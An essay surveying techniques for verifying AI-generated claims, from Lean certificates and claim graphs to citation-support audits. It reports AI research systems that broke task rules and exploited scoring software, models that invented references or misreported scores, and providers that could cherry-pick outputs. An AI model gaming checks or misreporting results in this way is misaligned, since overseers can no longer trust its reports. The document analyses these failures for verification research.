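In its largest test, Eigenius recomputed the statistics of a cancer study published in *Nature*. All 52 conclusions held, but the test found four discrepancies between the study's text and its data, including a sample size of 51 that the text gave as 54. These conclusions are graded "derived" because they start from laboratory measurements. The "verified" grade has so far been used only in a demonstration. Will and colleagues have machine-checked most of the theory behind the database but have not shown that the Rust program follows it, so users must still trust a good deal of ordinary software.

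### Certificates around a language model

Koomullil accepts that no proof will cover a model's reading of a text, and draws a *trust boundary* between the model and the software that uses its output. The model's scores, judgments and proposed actions cross the boundary as structured data, and Lean then checks what the software does with them. The framework's 22 types of certificate cover retrieval, chains of reasoning, agents' actions and other uses of the model's output.

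One type is used to decide whether to release an answer. A model splits the answer into weighted claims, and another model call scores whether each retrieved passage supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The remaining steps use only arithmetic. Fixed thresholds sort the claims into supported, contradicted, contested (strong evidence on both sides) and unknown. The system releases the answer only if the supported claims carry enough weight and the contradicted and contested ones carry little.

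Suppose an answer makes 20 equally weighted claims, one of which is that a patient's kidneys can tolerate a drug. The drug's label contradicts that claim, but passages support the other 19. A rule that requires only 90% support would release the answer. A rule that also limits contradicted and contested claims to 2% of the weight would block it, and Lean can certify that the software applied the rule correctly. If the scoring model misclassified the label as supporting the claim, the system would release the answer with an equally valid certificate.

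On questions from HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, this certificate caught every contradiction that Koomullil inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler test based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. Another type of certificate, which uses no axioms, checks an AI agent's actions against written conditions before they run. In a file-system test, it stopped 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, which was short of his 95% target but more than the 28% stopped by a list of forbidden commands. The remaining third got through because they met every condition he had written.

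Avni and colleagues narrow the task further with *proof-carrying output*, which applies to rules that a program can settle with a yes or no. A named authority publishes a rule φ, and an output y complies with it for a signed input x if φ(x, y) = 1. Their examples include calculating tax and checking an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. Before acting on the output, the user commits the query, rule, output, proof, time and validator version to a ledger that nobody can rewrite. An auditor can later establish what the user had checked and when.

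They exclude free-form prose and do not verify that the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct. A proof can therefore show that a tax bill follows from a signed income figure and the published tax rules, but not that the taxpayer earned that income.

### Proof that a record meets a rule

Many useful checks can be done with tools much simpler than Lean. SHACL is a standard language for stating what a knowledge graph must contain, for example that every temperature sensor has a unit. An ordinary SHACL report lists only violations, so a sensor that isn't in the report may have passed or may never have been checked.

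In *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs*, Fierro (2026) removes this ambiguity by returning an object for every check. A passing check returns a *satisfaction trace*, which contains the values and graph links that met the rule. A failing check returns a *failure witness*, which lists the candidates examined and what each lacked. In his example, an application needs three temperature sensors on an air-handling unit, each with a unit of measurement. The failure witness shows that the third sensor exists and lacks only its unit. The traces for the other two show that they use Fahrenheit, which suggests adding the same unit to the third.

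The median time to produce all this evidence was 2.07 times that of plain validation on 45 building models in one format, and 1.54 times on 19 models in another, excluding the time to load and prepare the data. That seems a modest increase for a record of every pass. But a trace shows only that the graph contains a Fahrenheit label, and the sensor may still report in Celsius.

The same limit applies to *EviGraph* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more ambitious system that recommends public services in Hong Kong. It separates the critical conditions for a recommendation, such as eligibility, from those that can wait, such as paperwork. A language model links each condition to evidence, and a deterministic checker rejects evidence about the wrong service or date. For example, a kindergarten vacancy today does not show that occasional child care will be available next month. The system recommends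 a service only if every critical condition has evidence, excludes it if evidence shows the person is ineligible, and otherwise tells the user to verify.

A simpler version that treated every missing detail as decisive recommended nothing. On the main set of test requests, EviGraph made 87% of the recommendations that the policy supported and none that it did not. But the reference answers also come from policy rules, not from families who tried to get a place. A rules-only baseline with no language model did about as well overall and clearly better on cases with altered evidence. Zhou and colleagues accordingly guarantee that every critical condition has evidence only if the model reads the request correctly and the policy lists the right conditions.

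### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest recent test of formal proof for AI-generated claims began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

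Coverage had been complete two months earlier, when OpenAI published only ten results. The company took responsibility for the correctness of those proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It describes the October manuscripts as raw research data and says that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A representative said about half were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

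Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. A claim graph would also have shown that the other two manuscripts depended on the faulty work. OpenAI plans to describe such dependencies better in future releases.

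Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Even a Lean proof may not show that the accompanying manuscript is correct. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written proof of the Navier–Stokes solution OpenAI released in September do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version describes a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

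## The case for recorded computation

The claims in OpenAI's manuscripts were theorems, so a formal proof was possible in principle. Most requests to AI systems are for other things, such as what a company sold last quarter or which of two programs runs faster, and those answers come from running code on data. Lean has to take the resulting figures, such as 112.3 and 100.0, as given. Supporters of recorded computation argue that because a program produced these figures, the system can keep the data and the code, and anyone who doubts a figure can *replay* the computation by running it again and comparing the results.

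Recorded computation requires much less of the generator than a proof does. An agent that analyses data has to write and run the code anyway, so recording it adds little work, and nobody has to translate a business question into a formal language. The evidence also comes from the machine that ran the code rather than from the model's account of what it did. When a language model writes "revenue was $112.3 million", it may have reproduced the figure incorrectly or made it up. The software around the model can prevent both errors by copying the figure from the computer's memory into the sentence. On this view, a formal proof is better evidence where one exists, but a method that covers most of a report is more useful than one that covers two lines of arithmetic.

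### How VeriGraph traces a claim to its data

VeriGraph, the data analysis system from Jin and colleagues, gives an AI agent a Python session and up to 50 rounds in which to write code and look at the results. As the agent works, the system builds a graph with two kinds of node. *Data nodes* are the source files and the variables that the code computes from them. *Claim nodes* are sentences. For the first two claims of the revenue report, the agent's code might look like this:

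```
now    = ledger[ledger.quarter == "2025Q3"].amount.sum() / 1e6
prev   = ledger[ledger.quarter == "2024Q3"].amount.sum() / 1e6
growth = 100 * (now / prev - 1)

c1 = bind("Third-quarter revenue was ${a:.1f} million, "
          "against ${b:.1f} million a year before.", a=now, b=prev)
c2 = bind("Revenue grew {g:.1f}%.", g=growth)
```

The first three lines create data nodes. The system compares the session's variables before and after each piece of code to find the new ones, and reads the code to find which earlier variables each new one uses. It links `growth` to `now` and `prev`, and those two to `ledger`, without the agent's help. The agent therefore can't forget to mention that C2 depends on the ledger, as it could if it wrote the links itself.

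The `bind` operation creates a claim from data. The agent supplies a sentence with blanks and names a variable for each blank. The system fills in the values, stores a copy of them, and rejects any sentence without blanks.

The `infer` operation derives a claim from other claims. For C5, the agent would list C3 and C4 as premises, write the conclusion, and explain the step. The system checks that the premises are existing claims and that the explanation is neither empty nor too long, but it doesn't check that the conclusion follows. During training, another model judged each inference and the agent earned a reward for the ones that passed, but the finished system answers questions without that judge.

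When the agent submits its final claims, the system follows the links backwards and keeps only the nodes that those claims depend on. It also keeps the source files and all the code in order, so a reader can recompute any value by running the code up to the line that produced it.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 units and ships 30 a day, so it will run out in four days, but a delivery takes six. The other two have enough stock to last until a delivery arrives. The agent binds the figures for A into claims and infers that A should be restocked first. Someone who disagrees can separately check the table, the arithmetic, the wording of each claim and the final inference.

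In the shortened code that Jin and colleagues print, the agent types the table's figures into the program, so a replay would reproduce any typing error. A stricter design would require every bound value to trace back to a file that the agent did not write.

### Real numbers, wrong descriptions

Jin and colleagues state that `bind` enforces "provenance, not semantic truth", and their longer example shows why the difference matters. The agent's report on 138,236 card payments contains 33 final claims, including one that the fee rates in the data run from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. The claim traces to a column in the data file, and a replay would give the same three numbers. But card fees are typically far below half of the purchase price, so the column is almost certainly in some other unit, such as hundredths of a percent. Jin and colleagues list the claim among their representative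 examples without comment.

An `infer` step in the same report is also wrong. The agent concluded that fraud risk was concentrated in three places, including payments with one authorization code and payments by credit card, because the underlying claims identified them "independently". But payments with other codes and payments not made by credit card both had a dispute rate of zero, so those two claims describe the same disputes.

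Neither mistake would show up in a replay. But the graph makes both much easier to find, because a reader who doubts the sentence about fees can go straight to the column behind it instead of searching through 29 rounds of code.

### What the Grounding Rate measures

Jin and colleagues measure the quality of their evidence with a *Grounding Rate*, the share of claims that a model judge finds supported. One model call splits each final answer into separate claims. Software then selects the evidence most similar to each claim in numbers and wording, and the judge decides whether that evidence supports the claim. VeriGraph scored 87.61%, compared with 78.52% for the next best system, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary Python tool.

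The judge was given different kinds of evidence for the two systems. It used the full record of the agent's reasoning, code and output for GPT-5.4, but used claim nodes for VeriGraph, which are already phrased as answers. Jin and colleagues define these nodes to include the final claim, so the judge may sometimes have compared an answer with its own text. Giving the judge the raw code output for every system would be fairer.

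A model can have a high Grounding Rate and still give poor answers. When Jin and colleagues left out the stage of training on complete tasks, the rate rose to 95.01%, but the overall task score fell from 73.68 to 37.78. The model had learned to attach evidence to claims, but not to combine those claims into a useful answer.

The task scores are better support for the approach. VeriGraph runs on a small open model with 8 billion parameters and scores 73.68, about the same as Claude 4.5 Opus with a Python tool (73.22), so building the graph apparently did not reduce its accuracy. When Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct final answers, both the task score and the Grounding Rate fell, which suggests that training has to aim for good records directly.

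### Checking the number on the screen

For long reports, VeriGraph has a language model turn the final claims into prose and instructs it not to invent facts. A model can still miscopy a figure. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) addresses this problem. For example, the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%, but a model that has just retrieved that figure may write 6%.

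In his protocol, the data source supplies a set of records, each with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value and a unit. When the model writes a number, it attaches the identifier of the record the number came from. The program that displays the answer looks up the record and compares the two values, then marks the number "verified" if they match or shows a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier gets no mark. Because the display program adds the mark, the model can't fake one by writing "verified" or drawing a tick.

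A policy sets what counts as a match. It might require exact equality for drug doses but allow rounding to one decimal place for growth figures. It can also accept "K" for thousands, or allow a margin of error when the text includes a word such as "about".

Solatorio proves that the protocol is sound. If the program marks a number t as verified under policy Π, then the set of records C contains a record c that matches it:

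t is verified ⇒ there is some c in C with R(t, c; Π) = 1

Here R is 1 when the policy accepts the match and 0 otherwise. The proof takes one line because the program awards the mark only after it finds such a record. By a companion theorem, a number is always unverified if it has no identifier, its identifier matches no record, or its value fails the comparison. This is the right default for an unreliable model because its errors can reduce *coverage*, the share of claims with evidence that passed a check, but can't weaken what the mark means.

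The theorem is easy to prove, but its value depends on how it defines a match. The rounding rule is looser than it looks because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6% gets the mark when the stored value is 5.7%, though Solatorio elsewhere treats that 6% as an error. A displayed 6.4% would also get the mark, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. Rounding only the stored value and requiring the displayed value to equal the result would exclude 6.4%.

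The comparison also leaves out the words around the number. "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7%" would get the mark if the model attached the record for growth, although a reader who opened the record would see the mismatch. Solatorio does not claim that the mark shows the data are true or the reasoning is sound, and he warns that users may think it shows both.

In the revenue report, the two totals in C1 could match stored values, but C2 would still need a recorded calculation for its 12.3% unless the company's database also stores growth rates.

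### Evidence before prose

A research paper contains more kinds of claims than a table of statistics. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) propose Chain-of-Evidence, a standard under which every claim in a paper must trace to a source through a recorded chain. To try to meet this standard, they built an AI system, also called ScientistOne, that reads the literature, writes and tests code, and then writes a paper. Google's July announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), uses a different name for the same system.

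ScientistOne attaches evidence to its claims before it writes the paper. A model first drafts an outline and tags every factual claim with a pointer to a line in the experiment log, an entry in a score file, a reference, or the result of an *ablation* (a test run with one component removed or changed). A program checks that each tagged item exists and that the headline score matches the best recorded run. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and another model call rewrites the outline to drop or soften whatever lacks support. The system then writes the paper and checks the claims again when the draft is done.

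For numbers, this last check compares the sentence with the log and allows a difference of 5%. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed, and most of the 12 failures were misreadings by the software, such as mistaking a chip's memory size for an experimental result. But 5% is generous. If the log records revenue of $112.3 million, a sentence putting it at $107 million would pass, and growth would appear to be 7% instead of 12.3%.

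ScientistOne strips the tags out of the finished paper, so someone who has only the paper can't trace a claim to its evidence. Publishing the tagged version as well would fix this with almost no extra work.

### An audit of 75 generated papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other AI research systems: AI Scientist-v2 from the company Sakana AI, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system tackled five problems in computer systems three times, which gave 75 papers. The audit made four checks on each system's papers:

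- **Scores.** Software ran the submitted code again and compared the result with the score in the paper. The audit left out one of the five problems, whose score depends on the speed of the hardware.
- **Task rules.** Model judges read the code for ways of getting a high score without solving the problem.
- **References.** Software looked up every reference in scholarly databases.
- **Methods.** Model judges compared the paper's description of its algorithm with the code.

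| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

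The result for references is the most convincing, partly because it has a simple explanation. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model write references from memory, and DeepScientist invented 21% of its references. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 take theirs from a database, and neither invented any. Retrieval therefore explains the result, since AI Scientist-v2 doesn't use ScientistOne's evidence tags. The three bad entries from AutoResearchClaw were all the same real paper under the wrong title, which came from a list that people had compiled by hand. The audit tested only whether each reference exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

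The other comparisons deserve more caution. Meng and colleagues designed the audit, built one of the five systems, and adapted the other four to the tasks. They attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations to its poor fit with the tasks, and they advise leaving it out of comparisons on rules and methods. The checks on rules and methods rest entirely on majority votes among model judges. The checks on scores and references also use a model in part, to find the score in the paper and to sort out references that nearly match. People reviewed every failure that the audit reported for scores, rules and references, but nobody estimated how many failures it missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's work, where a program exploited a gap in the scoring software and only one of five judges noticed.

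ScientistOne's one failure on methods was a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the code was a fixed routing procedure that used no language model. In Google's announcement, Meng and Pfister use the same phrase as an example of what the other systems wrote. A link from the announcement's sentence to the case behind it would have exposed the mix-up.

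### What a rerun catches

One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but its submitted code scores 22.79. The higher number came from an ablation, which used a different version of the program. A check that only searched the logs for 25.39 would have passed it. Rerunning the submitted code revealed the error. Evidence for a number therefore has to identify the exact run and code version that produced it.

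An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1. It had substituted its own measure, but the paper was internally consistent. Meng and colleagues point out that a reviewer who judged only the writing would have found nothing wrong.

A rerun can fail even when the original claim was true. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed in the audit because they needed helper files that the submission did not include. On one problem, the system had used a slightly different version of the scoring software, and on another, the scores varied by 2% to 3% from run to run because of unrecorded random choices. If a record omits the supporting files, software versions or random seeds, some honestly reported results will fail the check.

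Some steps, such as a web search or a price quotation, can't be checked by rerunning them because the answer may change within an hour. The log is then the only evidence of the original result, and it is weak evidence if the generator could have edited it. Google's system keeps the scoring software's output in a read-only record, which seems like the minimum for any design that relies on logs.

### Proving which model ran

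Readers usually can't rerun the language model either. A company could sell access to a large model but answer some questions with a cheaper one, and its customers would have no sure way to tell. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a lighter kind of proof than earlier cryptographic ones, which took the provider hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

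In the usual scheme, the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from the given input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the parameters or repeating the computation. As in proof-carrying code, the producer does the harder work.

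The proof shows the customer that the provider ran a particular model correctly on a given prompt and got this answer. The answer can still be false. If the model invents a reference, the provider can prove that the model produced exactly that reference. The proof also doesn't necessarily show that the answer was the first one. Unless the scheme fixes the random choices in advance, a provider could run the model a hundred times and send a proof for the answer it liked best.

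A claim graph could still use such proofs for a narrower purpose. Many statuses depend on a model verifier's verdict, and a proof could show that the model named in the record, not a cheaper substitute, produced that verdict from the recorded evidence.

### Replaying the revenue figures

Suppose a reader has the ledger file, its hash, and the code for C1 and C2. The reader can use the hash to confirm that the file is the one the system used, then run the code and get 112.3, 100.0 and 12.3%. This confirms part of C1, that this query on this file returns these totals, and it confirms that C2 follows from C1. The reader doesn't have to trust the generator on either point.

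The query may still not measure what the reader has in mind. For example, the company may have bought a smaller firm in the spring, whose $6.3 million of sales appear in this year's total but not in last year's. Both claims would still be true as worded, and every replay would confirm them. But the original business would have grown by only 6.0%, and if its prices rose 8%, it would have sold about 1.9% less by volume. An attentive reader could see from the code that the query doesn't adjust for the purchase, but only if they already knew about it.

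Replaying a query cannot detect errors in the ledger itself. If a clerk entered an invoice twice, the query returns the same inflated total every time, so further replays add no evidence. To find the error, someone has to compare the ledger with a record that the company's bookkeepers did not produce, such as a bank statement or a customer's own accounts. The evidence for C1 then depends partly on a document that somebody else wrote, as the evidence for C3 does from the start.

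## The case for cited sources

Most of what people know about the world comes from other people. An analyst who wants to know what a company charged last July has to rely on someone who wrote it down. Proof and replay don't remove this reliance, since both start from figures that somebody recorded. On this view, a claim about the world should carry the passage that supports it and the chain of documents linking that passage to whoever first observed the fact.

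Citations are also useful when the model generating the claims is unreliable. A model can invent a price rise, but it usually can't control what a newspaper reports, although somebody may plant a false page for it to find. Almost anyone can read a quoted passage, but few people can read a Lean proof or a database query. A citation also names someone who is answerable for the statement and can correct it.

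### Nanopublications

A footnote in a scientific paper usually points to another whole paper, and the reader has to find the sentence that matters. In 2010, Groth, Gibson and Velterop proposed a smaller unit in *The anatomy of a nanopublication*. A nanopublication contains one core scientific statement and its context, in a format that software can read. It has three main parts, and a short header joins them:

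- The *assertion* is the statement itself.
- The *provenance* describes where the statement came from.
- The *publication information* describes the nanopublication, including who made it, when, and under what licence.

The last two differ because a curator might publish a finding today that a laboratory made twenty years ago.

More than 10 million nanopublications are now public, according to Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*. They print a real one from CoreKB, a database of links between genes and cancers that they run at the University of Padua:

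| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The gene ANP32A is a tumour suppressor (a gene that restrains cancer) in pancreatic cancer. |
| Provenance | An automatic process derived the statement from CoreKB, by combining evidence from the scientific literature. |
| Publication information | The time of creation (29 November 2023, 15:49), the creator, the licence, the subject, and the dataset used, with its version and authors. |

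The assertion identifies the gene and the disease by their codes in standard databases, which helps because some papers call the same gene pp32. But the provenance lists no papers. A reader learns that a program produced the claim and which dataset it used, but not which experiment supports the claim.

### Identifiers that contain a hash

A citation is of little use if somebody can change the cited item afterwards. *Trusty URIs* (Kuhn and Dumontier, 2014) addresses this by putting a hash of the item's content into its web identifier. Anyone who finds a copy, even on a server they don't trust, can recompute the hash and check it against the identifier. For graph data, the software sorts the statements before hashing, so the hash is the same in any file format.

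A nanopublication's identifier contains a hash of the nanopublication's content, and that content includes the identifier. Kuhn and Dumontier's software therefore leaves a blank where the hash will go, computes the hash, and then fills in the blank. To check the result, it blanks out the hash and repeats the computation.

If one nanopublication cites another by such an identifier, its hash also depends on the content of the one it cites. A single identifier therefore fixes the whole tree of references below it. An author can still publish an altered version under a new identifier and pretend it is the original, but only until someone else has linked to the old one. Someone also has to keep copies, and *Nanopublications* (2018) describes an open network of fifteen servers in nine countries that did so.

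The ANP32A example doesn't have this protection. Its identifier ends in an ordinary 32-character code, whereas Kuhn and Dumontier's scheme would produce one with 45 characters. When Menotti and colleagues added another part to the nanopublication, its address stayed the same.

### Support and challenge

Four years after the first proposal, Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, objected that nanopublications model a statement but not the argument for it. Their example is "mosquitos transmit malaria". Today a database can store that sentence by itself because nobody disputes it, but in the late nineteenth century it was an open question, and a researcher would have had no reason to believe it without supporting evidence.

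A *micropublication* can be as small as a statement with its author's name. In its fullest form, it adds everything relevant to the statement, including data, methods, and other statements that support or challenge it. Supporting statements can have their own support, so a reader can follow the links down to an experiment. The statement stays in the author's own words, with all its qualifications, and a formal translation is optional.

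Clark and colleagues wanted complete chains because ordinary citations often don't lead back to evidence. They cite Greenberg's study of more than 300 papers on one neuromuscular disorder, which found that reviews in reputable journals presented some statements as fact even though they ultimately rested on no evidence. The distortion had built up gradually as papers cited one another.

Challenge links are a useful addition to a claim graph because they record evidence against a claim. With dependencies alone, the graph can record that the news article supports C3, the claim that prices rose 8%, but it can't record that a price list shows 6% unless someone writes a rival claim. A challenge link attaches the price list to C3, where a reader will see it.

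Clark and colleagues write that earlier attempts to have authors formalize their claims faltered because authors have little incentive to do work beyond publishing. Software that reads papers can now do much of this formalizing, though it makes mistakes.

### 197,511 claims about genes and cancer

To build the CoreKB database, a program reads sentences in medical papers and decides whether each gene promotes a cancer, suppresses it, or merely indicates it. The database counts a claim as reliable if enough of the evidence is informative and the most likely label's probability exceeds the next one's by more than 0.4.

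One claim may draw on many papers, but an ordinary nanopublication has room for only one source. Menotti and colleagues therefore added a part that lists every supporting and conflicting sentence, along with the program's probability that the claim is true. They published 197,511 claims, including 41,339 that they had graded unreliable because the evidence conflicts. Publishing these claims is better than dropping them because it lets readers see that a dispute exists.

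For ANP32A, the new part lists three supporting sentences and one conflicting one, with a probability of 0.75. But the sentence labelled as conflicting states that the gene's expression "inhibits pancreatic cancer cell growth", which is what a tumour suppressor does. All four sentences also appear to come from one paper, since this one reads like a title and the other three like the abstract below it. If so, the evidence is a single paper that supports the claim. CoreKB stores the article behind each sentence, so it could count articles instead of sentences.

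Menotti and colleagues then gave three language models each of 45,649 reliable claims, with up to fifteen sentences of context on each side, and asked for the probability that the claim is true. For the ANP32A claim, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini both estimated 0.1, while Llama 3.1 405B estimated at least 0.8. The researchers judged the claim highly reliable, so they marked only Llama's estimate as correct. On a random sample of 200 claims, they accepted 75% of DeepSeek's estimates, 58% of GPT-4o mini's and 76% of Llama's. GPT-4o mini gave the same estimate, 0.85, for 51% of all the claims.

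These models date from 2024, and newer ones would presumably do better, but they wouldn't fix a flaw in how Menotti and colleagues combined the ratings. They multiplied each model's estimate by its accuracy and divided the total by three, so a claim scores only 0.70 even when all three models rate it as certain. Dividing by the sum of the accuracies would give it a score of 1.

### What it means for a source to support a claim

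The disagreement over ANP32A is partly about what "support" means. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a definition that fits a claim graph well. Let s be a statement, t the time at which someone makes it, and P the passages it cites. Then:

A statement s, read as of time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

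The statement has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because it leaves out who he was and when. C3 has the same problem, because "Prices rose 8% on 1 July" doesn't identify the company or the year. In a report, the surrounding text supplies both, but a reader may see a graph node without that text, so the node should store the complete statement.

A cited passage can support a claim without containing the claim's words. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, because any reader can calculate his age from those dates. Other cases depend on what the reader already knows. A passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of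 the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. Even so, trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement when judging whether passages supported statements.

The definition deliberately leaves out whether the source is right, so an unreliable website can fully support a false claim. A true claim also fails if the cited page doesn't mention it. Leaving out the source's accuracy is sensible because two readers who disagree about a newspaper's reliability can still agree on what it printed.

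### Three checks on a citation

A citation can fail in three ways, so a claim graph needs three checks:

1. The source exists.
2. The source contains the passage.
3. The passage supports the claim.

A deterministic checker can do the first two by fetching the page and searching for the quoted words. The third needs a person or a model verifier.

**Existence.** Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten AI systems, including two *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. Rao and colleagues counted an address as invented if it also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. By that test, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were invented. Google's Gemini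 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. Rao and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, but that is doubtful, because a real page that vanished before the archive copied it would count as invented.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues examined 168,021 web addresses from three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that answered expert questions in 32 fields. About 8% did not open. When the models could test addresses with a tool and revise their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. Another 10% to 20% stayed unclassified because of obstacles such as paywalls and blocked access, though most of those sampled worked in a real browser. The tool tests only whether a page opens, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with any live page. The researchers did not test whether the replacements supported the claims.

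**The passage.** There is little evidence on the second check, because research agents often cite a page without quoting from it. Rao and colleagues describe invented quotations as a separate failure and leave measuring their frequency to later work. Software can prevent this failure. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature of Anthropic's programming interface that returns a pointer to the exact characters in the source document, so a checker can look up the passage without trusting the model's copy of it.

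**Support.** This is where current systems fail most often. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, gave 14 models the same search agent and drew on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence of the resulting reports with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the 11 commercial models, including the best and the worst on support:

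| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore nearly always find a working page on the right subject, and may wrongly conclude that the citations are sound. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above Sonnet 4.5.

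The true rates of support are probably somewhat higher than these. If a sentence has no citation, the program gives it the next one in the passage, even if that citation was meant for a different sentence. If a sentence draws on two sources, the judge compares it with each separately, so it can fail twice even when the two together support it. A failure means only that the judge found no clear support, not that it found the sentence false. Still, these rules probably don't explain the whole gap between 94% on topic and 48% supported for GPT-5.4. A claim graph would avoid the first two problems, because each claim is linked to its own sources and can record whether it needs all of them or any one.

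More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models confuse facts from different sources when there are too many to combine. The decline for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss, although the starting figures may rest on few citations (78.6%, the exact figure for GPT-5.4, is 11 out of 14) and longer research may also produce more sentences that are scored harshly.

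AI research agents face a trade-off between the quantity and accuracy of their citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report, far more than its rivals, while Perplexity's research agent cited more accurately.

### Where citations go wrong

A deep-research system often divides the work among several agents, so the agent that writes the final sentence may never have seen the source. If an earlier agent misread the page, the writer can repeat that agent's notes faithfully and still make an unsupported claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) sets out to locate such mistakes in three open-source systems by checking about 200 sampled sentences from each agent against what that agent received. A claim graph that stored the intermediate notes as nodes would make such checks routine.

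Search causes a different failure. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests a model small enough to run on a personal device, distinguishes citing a source that doesn't support the claim from citing the wrong sources. The system's citation recall, roughly the share of the right sources that the report cites, stayed near 40% because the search step didn't find the rest. Checking the citations in a finished report can't reveal what the search missed.

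*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with AI, relies proportionally less on academic and journalistic publications than Wikipedia does. The comparison classifies the sources but doesn't test whether they support the articles. A page could therefore pass or fail the third check whether it cites academic papers or company websites.

### Tracing claims across a society

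Supporters of this view would like every public claim to have such a record. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes *provenance tracing*, which would let a reader tap a claim in a news article or a chatbot's answer and see the chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions about method, and a reliability score for each link. AI systems would split documents into single claims and follow each claim's citations backwards, guessing at links that the author left out. An algorithm would calculate the scores and look for circular citations, where two sources rely on each other. Public databases would store the results so that nobody has to trace a popular claim twice.

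Forethought, a research organisation, sees no obvious technical barrier, but warns that errors accumulate when a model builds on the output of earlier runs. The measured rates suggest that this problem is serious. If each link in a chain had the 77% support rate of the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test, and failures were independent, a chain of three links would hold only about 46% of the time. Cost and adoption are also obstacles, because the system seems most useful once it covers a lot.

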